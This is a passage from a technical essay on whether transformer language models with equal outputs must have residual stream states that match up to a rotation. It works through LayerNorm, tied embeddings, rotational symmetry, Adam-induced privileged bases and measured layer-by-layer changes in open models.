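Khilar also tested how output errors affect the result by adding random noise to the logits of a toy model with 64 coordinates. The error in the recovered output matrix was proportional to the noise, at about 0.036 times its size. This suggests that the rotation result still holds approximately when outputs are only nearly equal, at least if the states are well spread and the logits are close for all tokens. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that the logits are close for all tokens.

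The result also weakens one piece of evidence that training favours particular scales. When two Pythia-160M seeds were compared, an arbitrary matrix did only slightly better than a Procrustes fit. But equal outputs would already force the normalized states to match up to a rotation, and the final embeddings would come close to this if the gains were nearly uniform. The small gap between the two fits may therefore show no more agreement than equal outputs would require.

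### What LayerNorm's bias changes

With LayerNorm, n(x) lies on a sphere in the hyperplane of vectors whose coordinates sum to zero. Most versions also add a learned bias β after applying the gains, so f(x) = G n(x) + β.

Because of the hyperplane, no LayerNorm model can meet the diversity condition in the theorem of Nielsen and colleagues as stated. The condition requires M linearly independent differences f(x) − f(x_0). The bias cancels in these differences, which leaves G(n(x) − n(x_0)), and such vectors span at most M − 1 dimensions. This excludes even GPT-2, which they use as an example of a model with enough tokens. The linear match between final embeddings still holds, because the original version of the theorem by Roeder and colleagues needs only diverse unembeddings in both models. The matching relation between unembeddings also holds if the bias moves the embeddings off the hyperplane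 through the origin, as Finlayson and colleagues describe, because the embeddings themselves can then span all M dimensions.

The bias also adds a term to step 2, which becomes

n(x) = B n′(x) + c, with c = G^(−1)(Aβ′ − β).

A nonzero c would move the centre of the sphere. We therefore need a stronger assumption than we did without the bias, namely that the normalized states lie on no other quadric in the hyperplane, wherever that quadric is centred. Under that assumption, B must map one sphere onto the other with the centres matching, so c = 0. Within the hyperplane, B is still a rotation or reflection, as it was without the bias, and the biases satisfy β = Aβ′.

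### Models that use one table at both ends

Some models tie their embeddings, meaning they look up the starting states h_0 in the same table of vectors that they use as the unembedding. In those models, a constraint on the unembeddings also constrains the first state of the residual stream.

The second half of the theorem gives g_0(y) = A^(−T) g_0′(y), where g_0(y) is the difference between the vectors of token y and a reference token. With A = G Q G′^(−1), this becomes

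g_0(y) = G^(−1) Q G′ g_0′(y).

In a tied model, these differences are also differences between starting states. Suppose all the gains equal γ in the first model and γ′ in the second. The equation then reduces to g_0(y) = (γ′/γ) Q g_0′(y). The same Q that relates the directions of the last states also relates the token embeddings at the input, up to one scale factor and one shift shared by all tokens. Equal outputs therefore constrain the input embeddings as well as the last states.

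Unequal gains distort the relation at the input. Let Q be the identity, and let the gains be (2, 1) in the first model and (1, 1) in the second. The normalized last states are then identical, but the first coordinate of every embedding difference is half as large in the first model. No rotation or common scale factor undoes that. Since the gains are known weights, we can correct for them by multiplying each table's differences by that model's final gains. This gives G g_0(y) = Q G′ g_0′(y), an exact rotation. With LayerNorm, the same relation holds after subtracting each vector's mean. We can therefore test the relation directly in tied models using only their weights.

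GPT-2, Gemma 3 and the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 tie their input and output embeddings. Pythia, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss models use separate tables. The theorem does not constrain the input table of an untied model, so two such models could in principle produce equal outputs even if no simple map relates their input embeddings.

### One rotation for the whole stream

Using the same Q at both ends fits the symmetry described earlier, which rotates everything that blocks write to the stream and undoes the rotation wherever they read from it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved this symmetry for transformers with RMSNorm and used it to compress language models. It requires folding the gains into the neighbouring matrices first, because gains act on individual coordinates and do not commute with a rotation. (In a tied model, folding the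 final gains into the unembedding unties it from the embedding.) Q must then apply to the starting vectors and the unembedding as well as every block.

We can follow this in the two-coordinate model, with the rotation that sends (a, b) to (0.6a − 0.8b, 0.8a + 0.6b).

| | Original model | Rotated model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (1, 1) | (−0.2, 1.4) |
| Attention update | (0, 6) | (−4.8, 3.6) |
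| State after attention | (1, 7) | (−5, 5) |
| Feed-forward update | (6, −6) | (8.4, 1.2) |
| Last state | (7, 1) | (3.4, 6.2) |
| Unembedding of red | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Both last states have a root mean square of 5, so the final embeddings are (1.4, 0.2) and (0.68, 1.24), and the logit of red is 1.4 in both models. The hidden neuron in the feed-forward block also computes the same number in both models, because its input weights undo the rotation before the nonlinearity acts.

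The rotation must be the same at every layer. Suppose we rotate the stream up to the feed-forward block but let that block write in the original coordinates. The block's update is (6, −6), and the skip connection, which carries the old state forward for the addition, delivers the rotated state (−5, 5). The sum is (1, −1), so red's probability falls from 74% to 67% and blue's rises from 4% to 24%. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a separate rotation for each block because they had found that the signals at different blocks did not line up. To do this, they had to insert a matrix into every skip connection to convert the old coordinates into the new ones. An ordinary transformer has no such matrix, so this symmetry can relate two ordinary transformers only through a single Q.

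LayerNorm needs one more step because it subtracts the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this centring singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, which a general rotation would move. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the mean from the starting vectors and from what each block adds to the stream. The LayerNorms then have no mean to remove and behave like RMSNorm. Theus and colleagues extend the symmetry to models of different widths with a rectangular matrix that maps a narrow stream into a wider one without changing lengths or angles.

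If this symmetry relates two models, the same Q relates their states and updates at every layer. The symmetry produces equivalent copies of a given model, but two models with equal outputs need not be such copies. The pair with the extra feed-forward block had equal outputs, yet no single rotation, even with an overall scale factor, relates their last states. The symmetry also does not imply that two training runs end in rotated copies of the same network. Testing that requires experiments that align trained models with one rotation.

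### Axes that training favours

In trained models, some coordinates of the residual stream have a special role, though none should if every rotated copy computes the same function. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports a few coordinates with extreme values in a model with 200 million parameters. The paper measures this with kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for normally distributed numbers and higher when a few values are far larger than the rest. The kurtosis of the model's states was far above 3 and fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

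The function did not need these axes. When Elhage, Lasenby and Olah switched to an RMSNorm with a single gain and rotated the weights of the trained model, its loss barely changed. They also trained models with fixed random rotations inserted wherever a block reads from or writes to the stream, either one shared rotation or a different one each time. These models performed as well as the original, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream. (Different rotations are harmless here because they are in place from the start, and the weights learn to compensate for them.)

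Elhage, Lasenby and Olah suspected the optimizer, Adam, which most language models of the time used. Adam scales the step for each weight by the recent size of that weight's own gradients, so its path depends on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model with two optimizers. Its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with gradient descent plus momentum, which does not depend on the choice of axes. The run with momentum needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The experiment used one small model and a dataset of children's stories, but the difference in kurtosis is so large that Adam is very probably the main cause.

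*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) shows the mechanism inside attention heads, which have a similar rotational symmetry. Singh trained two copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function. Their query and key matrices differed by a rotation in each head that left the product of the two matrices unchanged. The copies stayed equivalent up to rounding error under gradient descent. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their query-key products differed by 56%. So two models can start with identical outputs and still learn different weights only because their weights are stored in different coordinates. Singh did not test rotations of the residual stream.

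A favoured set of axes would help with identifiability only if the axes matched across models. Adam treats reordered or sign-flipped coordinates alike, so the axes of models trained from different seeds could match at best up to reordering and sign changes. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, looked for such matches among 12 language models. They used part of a set of 627 sentences to pair each coordinate of one model with the most similar coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. It averaged 0.27 for the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The models' own axes had the advantage in all 12 comparisons, and in a separate test on Pythia models of five sizes, this advantage grew from about 0.003 before training to 0.014 at the end. But the models' own axes did far worse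 than the best rotation the researchers could find.

The two Pythia-160M seeds in the earlier comparison are consistent with this, since a Procrustes fit matched them much better than a reordering with sign changes. Training favours some axes, but too weakly or too inconsistently for reordering and sign changes to replace the rotation when comparing two models.

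## The argument from additive layers, premise by premise

If two models produce equal outputs and their normalized states are varied enough, their final residual stream states are the same up to a rotation and a positive scale for each text. The argument from additive layers is an attempt to extend this result to earlier layers, and its strongest form has four steps.

1. If two transformers have equal outputs, one matrix B maps the first model's last states to the second's, so that h′_L(x) = B h_L(x) for every text x.
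2. In each model, the last state is the starting embedding plus all the updates.
3. All these vectors belong to one space. Every block adds its update there, and the later blocks and the unembedding read the sum there.
4. An earlier state is a partial sum of the same vectors in the same space, so nearly the same B should map h_l(x) to h′_l(x).

This B maps from the first model to the second, in the opposite direction to the matrix A in the identifiability theorem. Step 1 ignores the scale that normalization removes, and we add it back later.

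The idea has come up in several places, usually as a guess. A comment on *Hard-Coding Neural Computation*, a forum post about setting a transformer's weights by hand, suggests that a transformer has little incentive to give any two of its internal spaces the same meaning, but that residual connections probably tie together the meanings of the spaces along the stream. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (Brown, Vyas and Bansal, 2023) similarly suggests that the stream might push a network to keep its later coordinates roughly aligned with the token embedding at the input, so models that share an embedding might end up with matching coordinates.

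*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) raises the question of whether the guarantee for the last layer can extend to the intermediate layers in networks that recover hidden variables from data, but leaves it to future research. The one positive result it mentions, by Khemakhem and colleagues, uses induction forward through certain architectures, whereas the argument here has to work backwards from the last layer.

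### What a matching total leaves open

Let u_l be the update of block l. The first two steps together give one equation for each text:

h′_0 + u′_1 + … + u′_L = B (h_0 + u_1 + … + u_L)

This relates the two totals but does not pair any update in one model with an update in the other. The two-coordinate model from earlier started at (1, 1), added (0, 6) and then (6, −6), and finished at (7, 1). Adding the same two vectors in the opposite order also gives (7, 1), but the state in between is (7, −5) instead of (1, 7), and those two states are 117 degrees apart. This example is only arithmetic for one text, and a network has to compute its updates from its input. However, explicit networks with equal outputs and different intermediate states exist.

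For a model with L blocks, the sum in the equation has L + 1 terms, each a function from texts to vectors. We can choose the second model's starting embedding and first L − 1 updates freely, then choose the last update to satisfy the equation, so L of the functions are free. For a model with 24 blocks and 768 coordinates, the size of GPT-2 Small, the terms contain 19,200 numbers per text, and the equation determines 768 of them. If both models tie their embeddings, the outputs also constrain the starting states, and the number of free functions falls by about one. The starting and final states are then largely fixed, but the states between them are still free.

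The count overstates the freedom of a real network, because a block cannot add an arbitrary function of the text. It has a finite number of weights, and its only inputs are the normalized states at its own position and, for attention, at earlier positions. If two texts of equal length lead to different outputs, their states after block l must differ in at least one position, because otherwise the later blocks would compute the same result for both. So no layer can discard information that the output depends on, but it can encode that information in any way that later blocks can decode.

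Trained models seem to use some of this freedom. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (Bali, Stanley et al., 2026) compared transformers trained from different seeds and found that the residual stream was much more stable than the attention heads, and that heads in the middle layers were the least stable. The study matched heads by where they attend, not by what they write to the residual stream, so this is indirect evidence about updates.

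### Sharing a space without sharing coordinates

Within a single model, the common space ties the layers together, because rotating successive blocks differently would require what *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes as a new operation on the skip path. But this only relates a model to rotated copies of itself, and two separately trained models need not be rotated copies of each other.

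A direction in the common space can also change its meaning from layer to layer. The logit lens applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate state to see which token the model would predict if it stopped there. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a forum post, explains that this assumes an early state already has the same geometry as a final-layer state. The Jacobian lens, a newer tool, does not make this assumption and corrects for changes across layers. Liang and colleagues list another tool, the tuned lens, which learns a matrix and a shift for the same purpose. These corrections would be unnecessary if step 3 guaranteed common coordinates.

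Elhage and colleagues also note that the stream is large compared with an attention head, which often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap. What a block writes stays in the stream unless a later block deletes it. The researchers saw hints of such deletion, including feed-forward neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights.

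Deletion is a serious problem for step 4. Suppose block 3 writes an intermediate result as 4 units along some direction, block 9 uses it, and block 12 subtracts it. The last state then has no trace of the result. Since B comes from the last states alone, we cannot use it to determine whether the second model has a version of the result, or where it keeps it.

### A bound from the length of the remainder

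The first two steps do still imply something about earlier states. Splitting both last states at block l turns step 1 into h′_l + R′_l = B h_l + B R_l, and rearranging gives

h′_l − B h_l = B R_l − R′_l

The mismatch between the earlier states therefore has length at most

‖B‖ ‖R_l‖ + ‖R′_l‖

where ‖B‖ is the largest factor by which B stretches any vector. For a rotation it is 1.

Suppose that B is the identity and that, after some late block, the state has length 9.5 and the remainder has length 1 in both models. The two states then differ by at most 2, about a fifth of their length. After an early block, the state might have length 1 and the remainder length 10, which gives a bound of 20. Two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so this bound adds no constraint. The vectors below reach the largest possible mismatch in each case.

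| | Late block | Early block |
|---|---|---|
| State, first model | (9.45, 1) | (0, 1) |
| State, second model | (9.45, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Remainder, first model | (0, −1) | (9.95, −1) |
| Remainder, second model | (0, 1) | (9.95, 1) |
| Last state, both models | (9.45, 0) | (9.95, 0) |
| Bound on the mismatch | 2 | 20 |
| Actual mismatch | 2 | 2 |
| Angle between the states | 12° | 180° |

In the early case the two states point in opposite directions, even though both models finish in the same place.

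When B is a rotation and both models have states of equal length and remainders of equal length, the bound is informative only if the remainder is shorter than the state. In that case, the angle between B h_l and h′_l is at most 2 arcsin(‖R_l‖ / ‖h_l‖). This limit is 11 degrees when the remainder is one tenth as long as the state, 60 degrees when it is half as long, and 90 degrees when it is 71% as long.

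Even with a tight bound, a linear probe can give opposite answers in the two models. In the late example, the states are only 12 degrees apart, but the second coordinate, which a probe could read, is 1 in one model and −1 in the other. This happens because the bound relies only on each state being close to its own model's last state. It gives no information about the part of the state that later blocks change, which may be what a researcher studying an intermediate layer wants to know about.

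For early layers, the same identity constrains the remainders instead. If B is a rotation, B R_l and R′_l can differ by at most the combined length of the two states. In the early example, two remainders of length 10 can differ by at most 2. In general, equal outputs constrain whichever part of the sum is longer. But a remainder is a sum of updates, and the individual updates are about as unconstrained as before.

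Putting the lost scale back weakens the result further. Normalization allows h′_L(x) = t(x) B h_L(x), with a positive number t(x) for each text, and the identity becomes

h′_l − B h_l = (t − 1) B h_L + B R_l − R′_l

Suppose the second model's last state is 20% longer than the first's for some text, while both remainders still have length 1. The new term then adds 1.9 to the late example's bound of 2, nearly doubling it. B could absorb a scale shared by all texts, but not one that varies between them. The limit on angles still holds, because it depends only on how far each state can point away from its own model's last state. This angle is at most arcsin(‖R_l‖ / ‖h_l‖) in the first model, the second model has a corresponding bound, and the limit is the sum of the two.

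Assuming that the remainders match, so that R′_l = B R_l, would remove the bound, but it would also assume the conclusion. Given h′_L = B h_L, the identity implies that the remainders match exactly when the earlier states do. Later blocks compute the remainder from the earlier states, but inferring similar remainders from this requires assuming that those states are already similar and that the later blocks of both models do the same thing with them. Working back one block at a time has the same problem, because getting from h′_L = B h_L to h′_(L−1) = B h_(L−1) requires that the two models' last updates match, which does not follow from equal outputs.

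### What training encourages without requiring it

I think most of the argument's appeal comes from an incentive rather than a constraint. A constraint has to hold for every pair of models with equal outputs, so a single exception refutes it. An incentive only means that some solutions need fewer resources or are easier for training to find, and it can be strong even if exceptions exist.

An early block might write its results in different coordinates from those the unembedding uses. The skip connection carries these results to the final normalization, whether or not any later block uses them. If they would disturb the prediction there, some later block has to translate or remove them, which takes up weights that could have been used for something else. Writing in the unembedding's coordinates avoids this, but a network with enough spare capacity can do the translation instead.

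The strength of this incentive depends on how the later blocks respond. A small change v in h_l changes the last state at the same position by about v + Jv, where the matrix J describes the later blocks' response. If J is small, v reaches the last state almost unchanged, so training favors a block that writes whatever directly improves the prediction. If J is large, the best v depends mostly on what the later blocks do with it, and the coordinates of the last state matter much less.

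*Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference* (Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues, 2017) argues that residual connections in ResNets, an earlier family of networks with additive connections, encourage features to move along the negative gradient of the loss from one block to the next. This supports the picture of later blocks gradually correcting the output of earlier ones. Two models may still make different corrections, because the gradient depends on each model's own weights.

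Brown and colleagues tested their suggestion on image networks. They measured how strongly the neurons of two networks correlate after reordering one network's neurons to best match the other's. The correlation between independently trained ResNets barely changed when they made the networks up to 32 times wider. It was lower than the correlation between two untrained networks at all but the narrowest widths. So independent training did not produce a common set of neurons.

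They then copied the first few blocks of a trained model into a second one, froze them, and trained the rest of the second model from a new random start. Freezing two blocks was enough to raise the correlation considerably in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Nothing forced the later blocks to adopt the first model's coordinates, so this is good evidence that they had an incentive to. However, the frozen blocks also gave both models the same early features, so the skip connections may not explain the whole effect.

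Evidence also comes from transformers that share no frozen blocks. Theus and colleagues aligned one trained model's weights with another's by searching for a single orthogonal matrix for the whole residual stream, along with matchings of neurons and attention heads. They then interpolated linearly between the two sets of weights and measured how far the loss rose above the level expected from the endpoints. They found paths with little or no such rise for pairs of independently trained GPT-2 models and pairs of vision transformers.

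One matrix was enough for all layers, as step 4 would lead us to expect, but this evidence is indirect. One version of the method chooses the alignment by minimizing the loss, and a low loss along the path does not show that the two models have matching states. The result also concerns only models produced by ordinary training, so it cannot show that equal outputs require common coordinates.

### Premises that would close the gap

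The simplest assumption to add would be that the remainders are short, which can be checked by measuring them in real models. Step 4 would then hold roughly as stated, apart from the scale of each text, with the same B and a known error.

Limits on what the later blocks can write would help even if the remainders were long. Suppose the stream has 768 coordinates and, in each model, only one attention head with 64 dimensions acts after block l. Then the vectors B R_l lie in one 64-dimensional subspace and the vectors R′_l lie in another, so the mismatch occupies at most 128 dimensions. Ignoring scale, B matches the earlier states exactly in the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 640.

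This limit doesn't apply to a whole block in a real model. The 12 heads in each attention block of GPT-2 Small can together write to all 768 dimensions. A feed-forward block can too, because it typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions (Elhage et al.). A useful premise about capacity would therefore have to limit which functions the later blocks can compute, not just where they can write.

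The extreme case is a model whose later blocks are all linear and act on each position separately, without normalization. Then h_L = C h_l and h′_L = C′ h′_l for some matrices C and C′. If C′ is invertible, we get

h′_l = C′^(−1) B C h_l

At each earlier layer, a single matrix still relates the two models' states, but it is generally not B, and it changes from layer to layer. Step 4 can therefore fail even when every layer of one model is an exact linear image of the corresponding layer in the other. A large mismatch under B also does not show that two layers are unrelated.

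Nelson and colleagues found a premise that also allows nonlinear blocks. If the computation from an earlier state to an identifiable output nearly preserves distances, then the earlier states of two models match up to a rotation or reflection, a shift and a bounded error. The map between these earlier states can also differ from B. The premise doesn't require short remainders either. If the later blocks together rotated every state by 90 degrees, they would preserve all distances, but the remainder would be 1.41 times as long as the state.

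## How much the later layers change the residual stream

The additive bound limits how much two models' earlier states can differ only if the remainder is shorter than the state. Several groups have measured how the residual stream grows and changes direction in open models, mostly to find out whether language models use their layers well. Like them, we count an attention block and the feed-forward block after it as one layer.

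### How fast states grow

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) uses a simple case to explain why states grow, in which every layer adds an update of length 1 in a direction unrelated to the others. Squared lengths then add up, so if we ignore the starting vector, the state after l layers has length √l. The remainder has length √(L − l), which is shorter than the state throughout the second half of the model. In the last third, the bound keeps the angle between two models' states below 90 degrees. This threshold is useful because two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always about 90 degrees apart.

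State lengths can grow much faster in real models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) gives the average state length at several layers of Gemma-2-27B, a Google model with 46 layers numbered from 0. These lengths set a minimum for the length of the remainder, because adding a vector cannot lengthen a state by more than the vector's own length.

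| Layer | Average state length | Minimum remainder | Minimum remainder / state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 940 | 42,000 | 45 |
| 12 | 3,300 | 39,600 | 12 |
| 31 | 19,400 | 23,500 | 1.2 |
| 42 | 29,200 | 13,700 | 0.47 |
| 43 | 25,100 | 17,800 | 0.71 |
| 45 (last) | 42,900 | 0 | 0 |

The remainder is at least as long as the state until the state reaches half its final length, about 21,450. That happens only after layer 31, so the bound gives no information about the first 32 layers, or 70% of the model. With updates of equal length, the state after 32 of the 46 layers would have 83% of its final length if the updates pointed in unrelated directions, and 70% if they all pointed in the same direction. The measured figure is 45%, so the later layers must write longer updates than the earlier ones.

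Between layers 42 and 43 the average length falls by about 4,100, so the bound is weaker after layer 43 than after layer 42, even though fewer layers remain. An update at layer 43 that points partly against the state is a more likely cause of this drop than the final normalization, which acts only after layer 45. The Gemma study attributes the drop to the normalization.

Looking only at length overstates the problem, because the outputs do not determine the length of the last state. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that an update parallel to the state mainly lengthens it without changing its direction. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that such an update also has little effect on the next block, because the block's input is normalized.

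The angle between h_l and h_L is therefore a better measure than the length of the remainder. As before, once a rotation has matched the two models' last states, the angle between their states after layer l is at most the sum of the two models' angles between h_l and h_L.

### How far each layer turns the state

In *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) measured the ratio of the length of each layer's update to the length of the state after it. Averaged over layers, the ratio ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-160M (12 layers) to 0.18 in Qwen3.5-27B (64 layers). They first averaged the states over all tokens of a passage, so the ratio for a single token may differ.

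An average over layers also hides how the ratio varies with depth. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that the relative size of updates in Llama 3.1 70B was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was weaker in the smaller Qwen 3 models they tested, and in Qwen 3 32B the late layers contributed more than the early ones.

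The updates also change direction. In the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues tested, updates in much of the first half pointed partly against the state, which removes information, while updates in the second half pointed partly along it. In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for this change in 12 Qwen2.5 models on three sets of problems, and found it between 56% and 75% of the way through the model in 35 of the 36 cases. Late updates therefore lengthen the state more than they turn it, which helps the bound on angles.

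*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how far each layer turns the state, using two million tokens of web text. In Pythia-410m, each middle layer turned the state by about 26 degrees, while the first and last layers turned it by close to 90. The Qwen2.5 models behaved similarly, but in the OPT models, an older family from Meta, the last layer did not turn the state much. The software library used in the paper appears to return Pythia's last state only after the final normalization, so part of the last turn may come from the normalization's gains and mean subtraction. The paper's script also records the angle between every state and the last one, which the bound depends on.

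Small turns can add up to a large one. If every turn goes in a new direction, the cosines multiply, and the 22 middle layers of Pythia-410m would together turn the state by about 84 degrees. This assumption is reasonable because Liu and colleagues found wide angles between successive updates. In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026), neighbouring states in the late layers have cosines above 0.95, so each layer can still turn the state by up to 18 degrees. Ten 18-degree turns in new directions would turn it by 53 degrees. *OrthoRank* (2025) shows that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, neighbouring layers have similar states but the final states have low cosine similarity with early ones.

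The first token of a text is an exception. Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers barely change the direction of its state, and Gahtan and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B this state can be 310 times as long as those at other positions. Averages over all positions can therefore be misleading. This does not affect the Gemma lengths, because the study left out the first 49 tokens of each story.

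Two layers can also have a high cosine because the states for all texts share a direction. Csordás and colleagues attribute the high cosines between neighbouring layers to a model's states tending to point in a narrow range of directions. If the angle to the last state is small for this reason, the bound mostly shows that the shared direction matches across models, and we learn little from it about what distinguishes one text from another.

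CKA scores between layers have a similar weakness. Gahtan and colleagues found average CKA scores of 0.86 to 0.99 between neighbouring layers in their models, but they also proved that adding updates to the residual stream is enough to make layers look alike. If the updates are unrelated and equal in size, the CKA between the states after i and j layers (i < j) is i/j, so the state halfway through a model would have a score of 0.5 with the last one. Their summary measure of similarity across all layers was about the same in trained models as in copies with random weights.

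Successive updates were also similar to each other, with CKA scores of 0.60 to 0.85. This is compatible with the wide angles that Liu and colleagues measured, because CKA ignores rotations. Two layers can both produce similar updates for the same texts, even if one layer's updates are perpendicular to the other's.

### Reading predictions from intermediate states

The logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to an earlier state, tests more directly whether that state uses the coordinates of the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. Early uses of the lens produced meaningful predictions from around the middle of a network. Its readings of early layers were often unreliable, however, which led Belrose and colleagues to introduce the tuned lens in 2023. In the notation of Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, the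 tuned lens computes

TunedLens(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l).

Training fits the matrix A_l and the shift b_l separately for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting probabilities and the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues found that, with this correction, predictions improve steadily from layer to layer.

In the two-coordinate model from earlier, the state was (1, 7) after the attention block and (7, 1) at the end. The logit lens turns (1, 7) into probabilities of 22% red and 74% green, whereas the model's output is 74% red and 22% green. If the earlier state had the two coordinates swapped for every text, a tuned lens could learn to swap them back and recover the right prediction.

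In large models, the plain logit lens matches the output only in the late layers. Hu and colleagues compared the lens's five most likely tokens with those of the final output. The average overlap first exceeded 30%, or one and a half tokens out of five, between 86% and 97% of the way through the model. The KL divergence from the output fell to half its maximum somewhat earlier, usually between 75% and 95% of the way through, but in one case at 7%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are somewhat unstable. Csordás and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the lens's predictions begin to approach the output around the middle of the model, roughly where the updates become smaller.

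A readable prediction means that some directions that matter for the output already have their final coordinates, but other directions may not. As in the identifiability proof, fixing the whole normalized state would take the right log-ratios for hundreds or thousands of tokens. Agreement on one or two likely tokens constrains far fewer directions, so the rest of the state could hold information in coordinates that differ between models.

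Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow predictions through the layers of four models. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the most likely token was one of the ten most common tokens in English text more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers changed about 80% of these early predictions. So an early state can be readable and still contain little of the final prediction.

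The tuned lens needs a separate map at each layer, which is evidence against the layers sharing coordinates. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because each map is also trained to predict what later layers will add. If later layers always doubled one coordinate, the best map would double it too, even if every layer used the same coordinates.

Evidence without this problem comes from steering directions, which are vectors that researchers add to the residual stream to strengthen a trait in the model's behaviour. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) compared these directions across the layers of models with 28 to 34 layers. The most stable one, for a risk-taking persona, still rotated by 60 to 66 degrees (a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5) between layers 14 to 16 apart. The other directions changed more, although the relations among directions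 within a layer stayed much the same from layer to layer.

The Gemma study found a similar stability in the relations among 171 emotion vectors. It compared the vectors' pairwise cosines at each layer with those at layer 31. The similarity was about 0.89 in the first 12 layers and 0.999 in layers 27 to 34. The model's input embeddings alone scored 0.88, which makes the early figure less impressive. However, concepts can keep their angles to one another while the whole set rotates from layer to layer. In that case, two models could have matching relations at every depth, but the rotation that matches their last states would not match their earlier ones.

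### Refinement and distinct stages

If later layers only refine an estimate that is already present, the earlier state should be close to the last one. The argument by Jastrzębski and colleagues supports this view, as do some experiments by Csordás and colleagues, who skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changed later updates much less than skipping one in the first half, but it affected the current prediction just as much. It had almost no effect on predictions at later positions, except for a few layers at the very end.

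In the second half of the model, later layers therefore respond only weakly to what a given layer writes, so training should push layers most strongly there to write in the coordinates of the last state. The logit lens also starts to work in that half.

But refinement need not follow a smooth path. Liu and colleagues distinguish between layers that take small steps along one path and layers that make similar corrections with different errors, which partly cancel when added. They favour the second explanation for most layers, partly because successive updates point in such different directions. They also found that the depth-dependent part of the loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, although both explanations can produce that pattern. If the errors do partly cancel, the sum of the updates is better determined than any single update, and two models could reach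 nearly the same sum with quite different updates.

Other evidence suggests that layers at different depths do different things. Csordás and colleagues cite a four-stage account by Lad and colleagues, in which a model first combines tokens into larger units, then builds features, then forms candidate predictions and finally sharpens them. To test for stages, Gupta and colleagues took the state at the answer position in a task with the answers "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. When they inserted it at an early layer, the model still output one of the four letters, but when they inserted it at a later layer, it output "positive" or "negative". The later layers were evidently no longer determining which answers the task allowed.

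The last layers often change the residual stream substantially. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how far the distances between states depart from distances along the branches of a tree. In most of the Qwen and Llama models it covers, this measure stayed high through the middle layers and fell sharply at the end. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages and found that states were generally arranged most strongly by the correct next token near the output, while similarities in meaning could remain visible in earlier layers. Changes at the end especially weaken the additive bound, because the remainder at every earlier layer includes them.

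### Where the bound becomes informative

The ratios from Gahtan and colleagues allow a rough estimate for six models. Let r be the length of a layer's update divided by the length of the state after it, and suppose that r is the same at every layer. If k layers remain and every update is perpendicular to everything already in the stream, the remainder is

√((1 − r²)^(−k) − 1)

times as long as the state. If every update points the same way as the state, the factor is (1 − r)^(−k) − 1, the largest that r allows. Llama-3.1-8B has an average r of 0.37. With four layers to go, its remainder would be 0.90 times as long as the state in the perpendicular case and 5.3 times as long in the aligned case.

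The last two columns show how many layers the model must complete before the remainder is shorter than the state.

| Model | Layers | Average r | Perpendicular updates | Aligned updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 10 (83%) | 12 (100%) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 14 (88%) | 16 (100%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 26 (81%) | 31 (97%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.37 | 28 (88%) | 31 (97%) |
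| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 33 (83%) | 38 (95%) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 43 (67%) | 61 (95%) |

The perpendicular case is probably more realistic, because the angles between successive updates are wide. At the depths in that column, each state is less than 45 degrees from its own model's last state, so the states of two such models are less than 90 degrees apart. Aligned updates lengthen the remainder without turning the state, so the bound on length is much too pessimistic for them.

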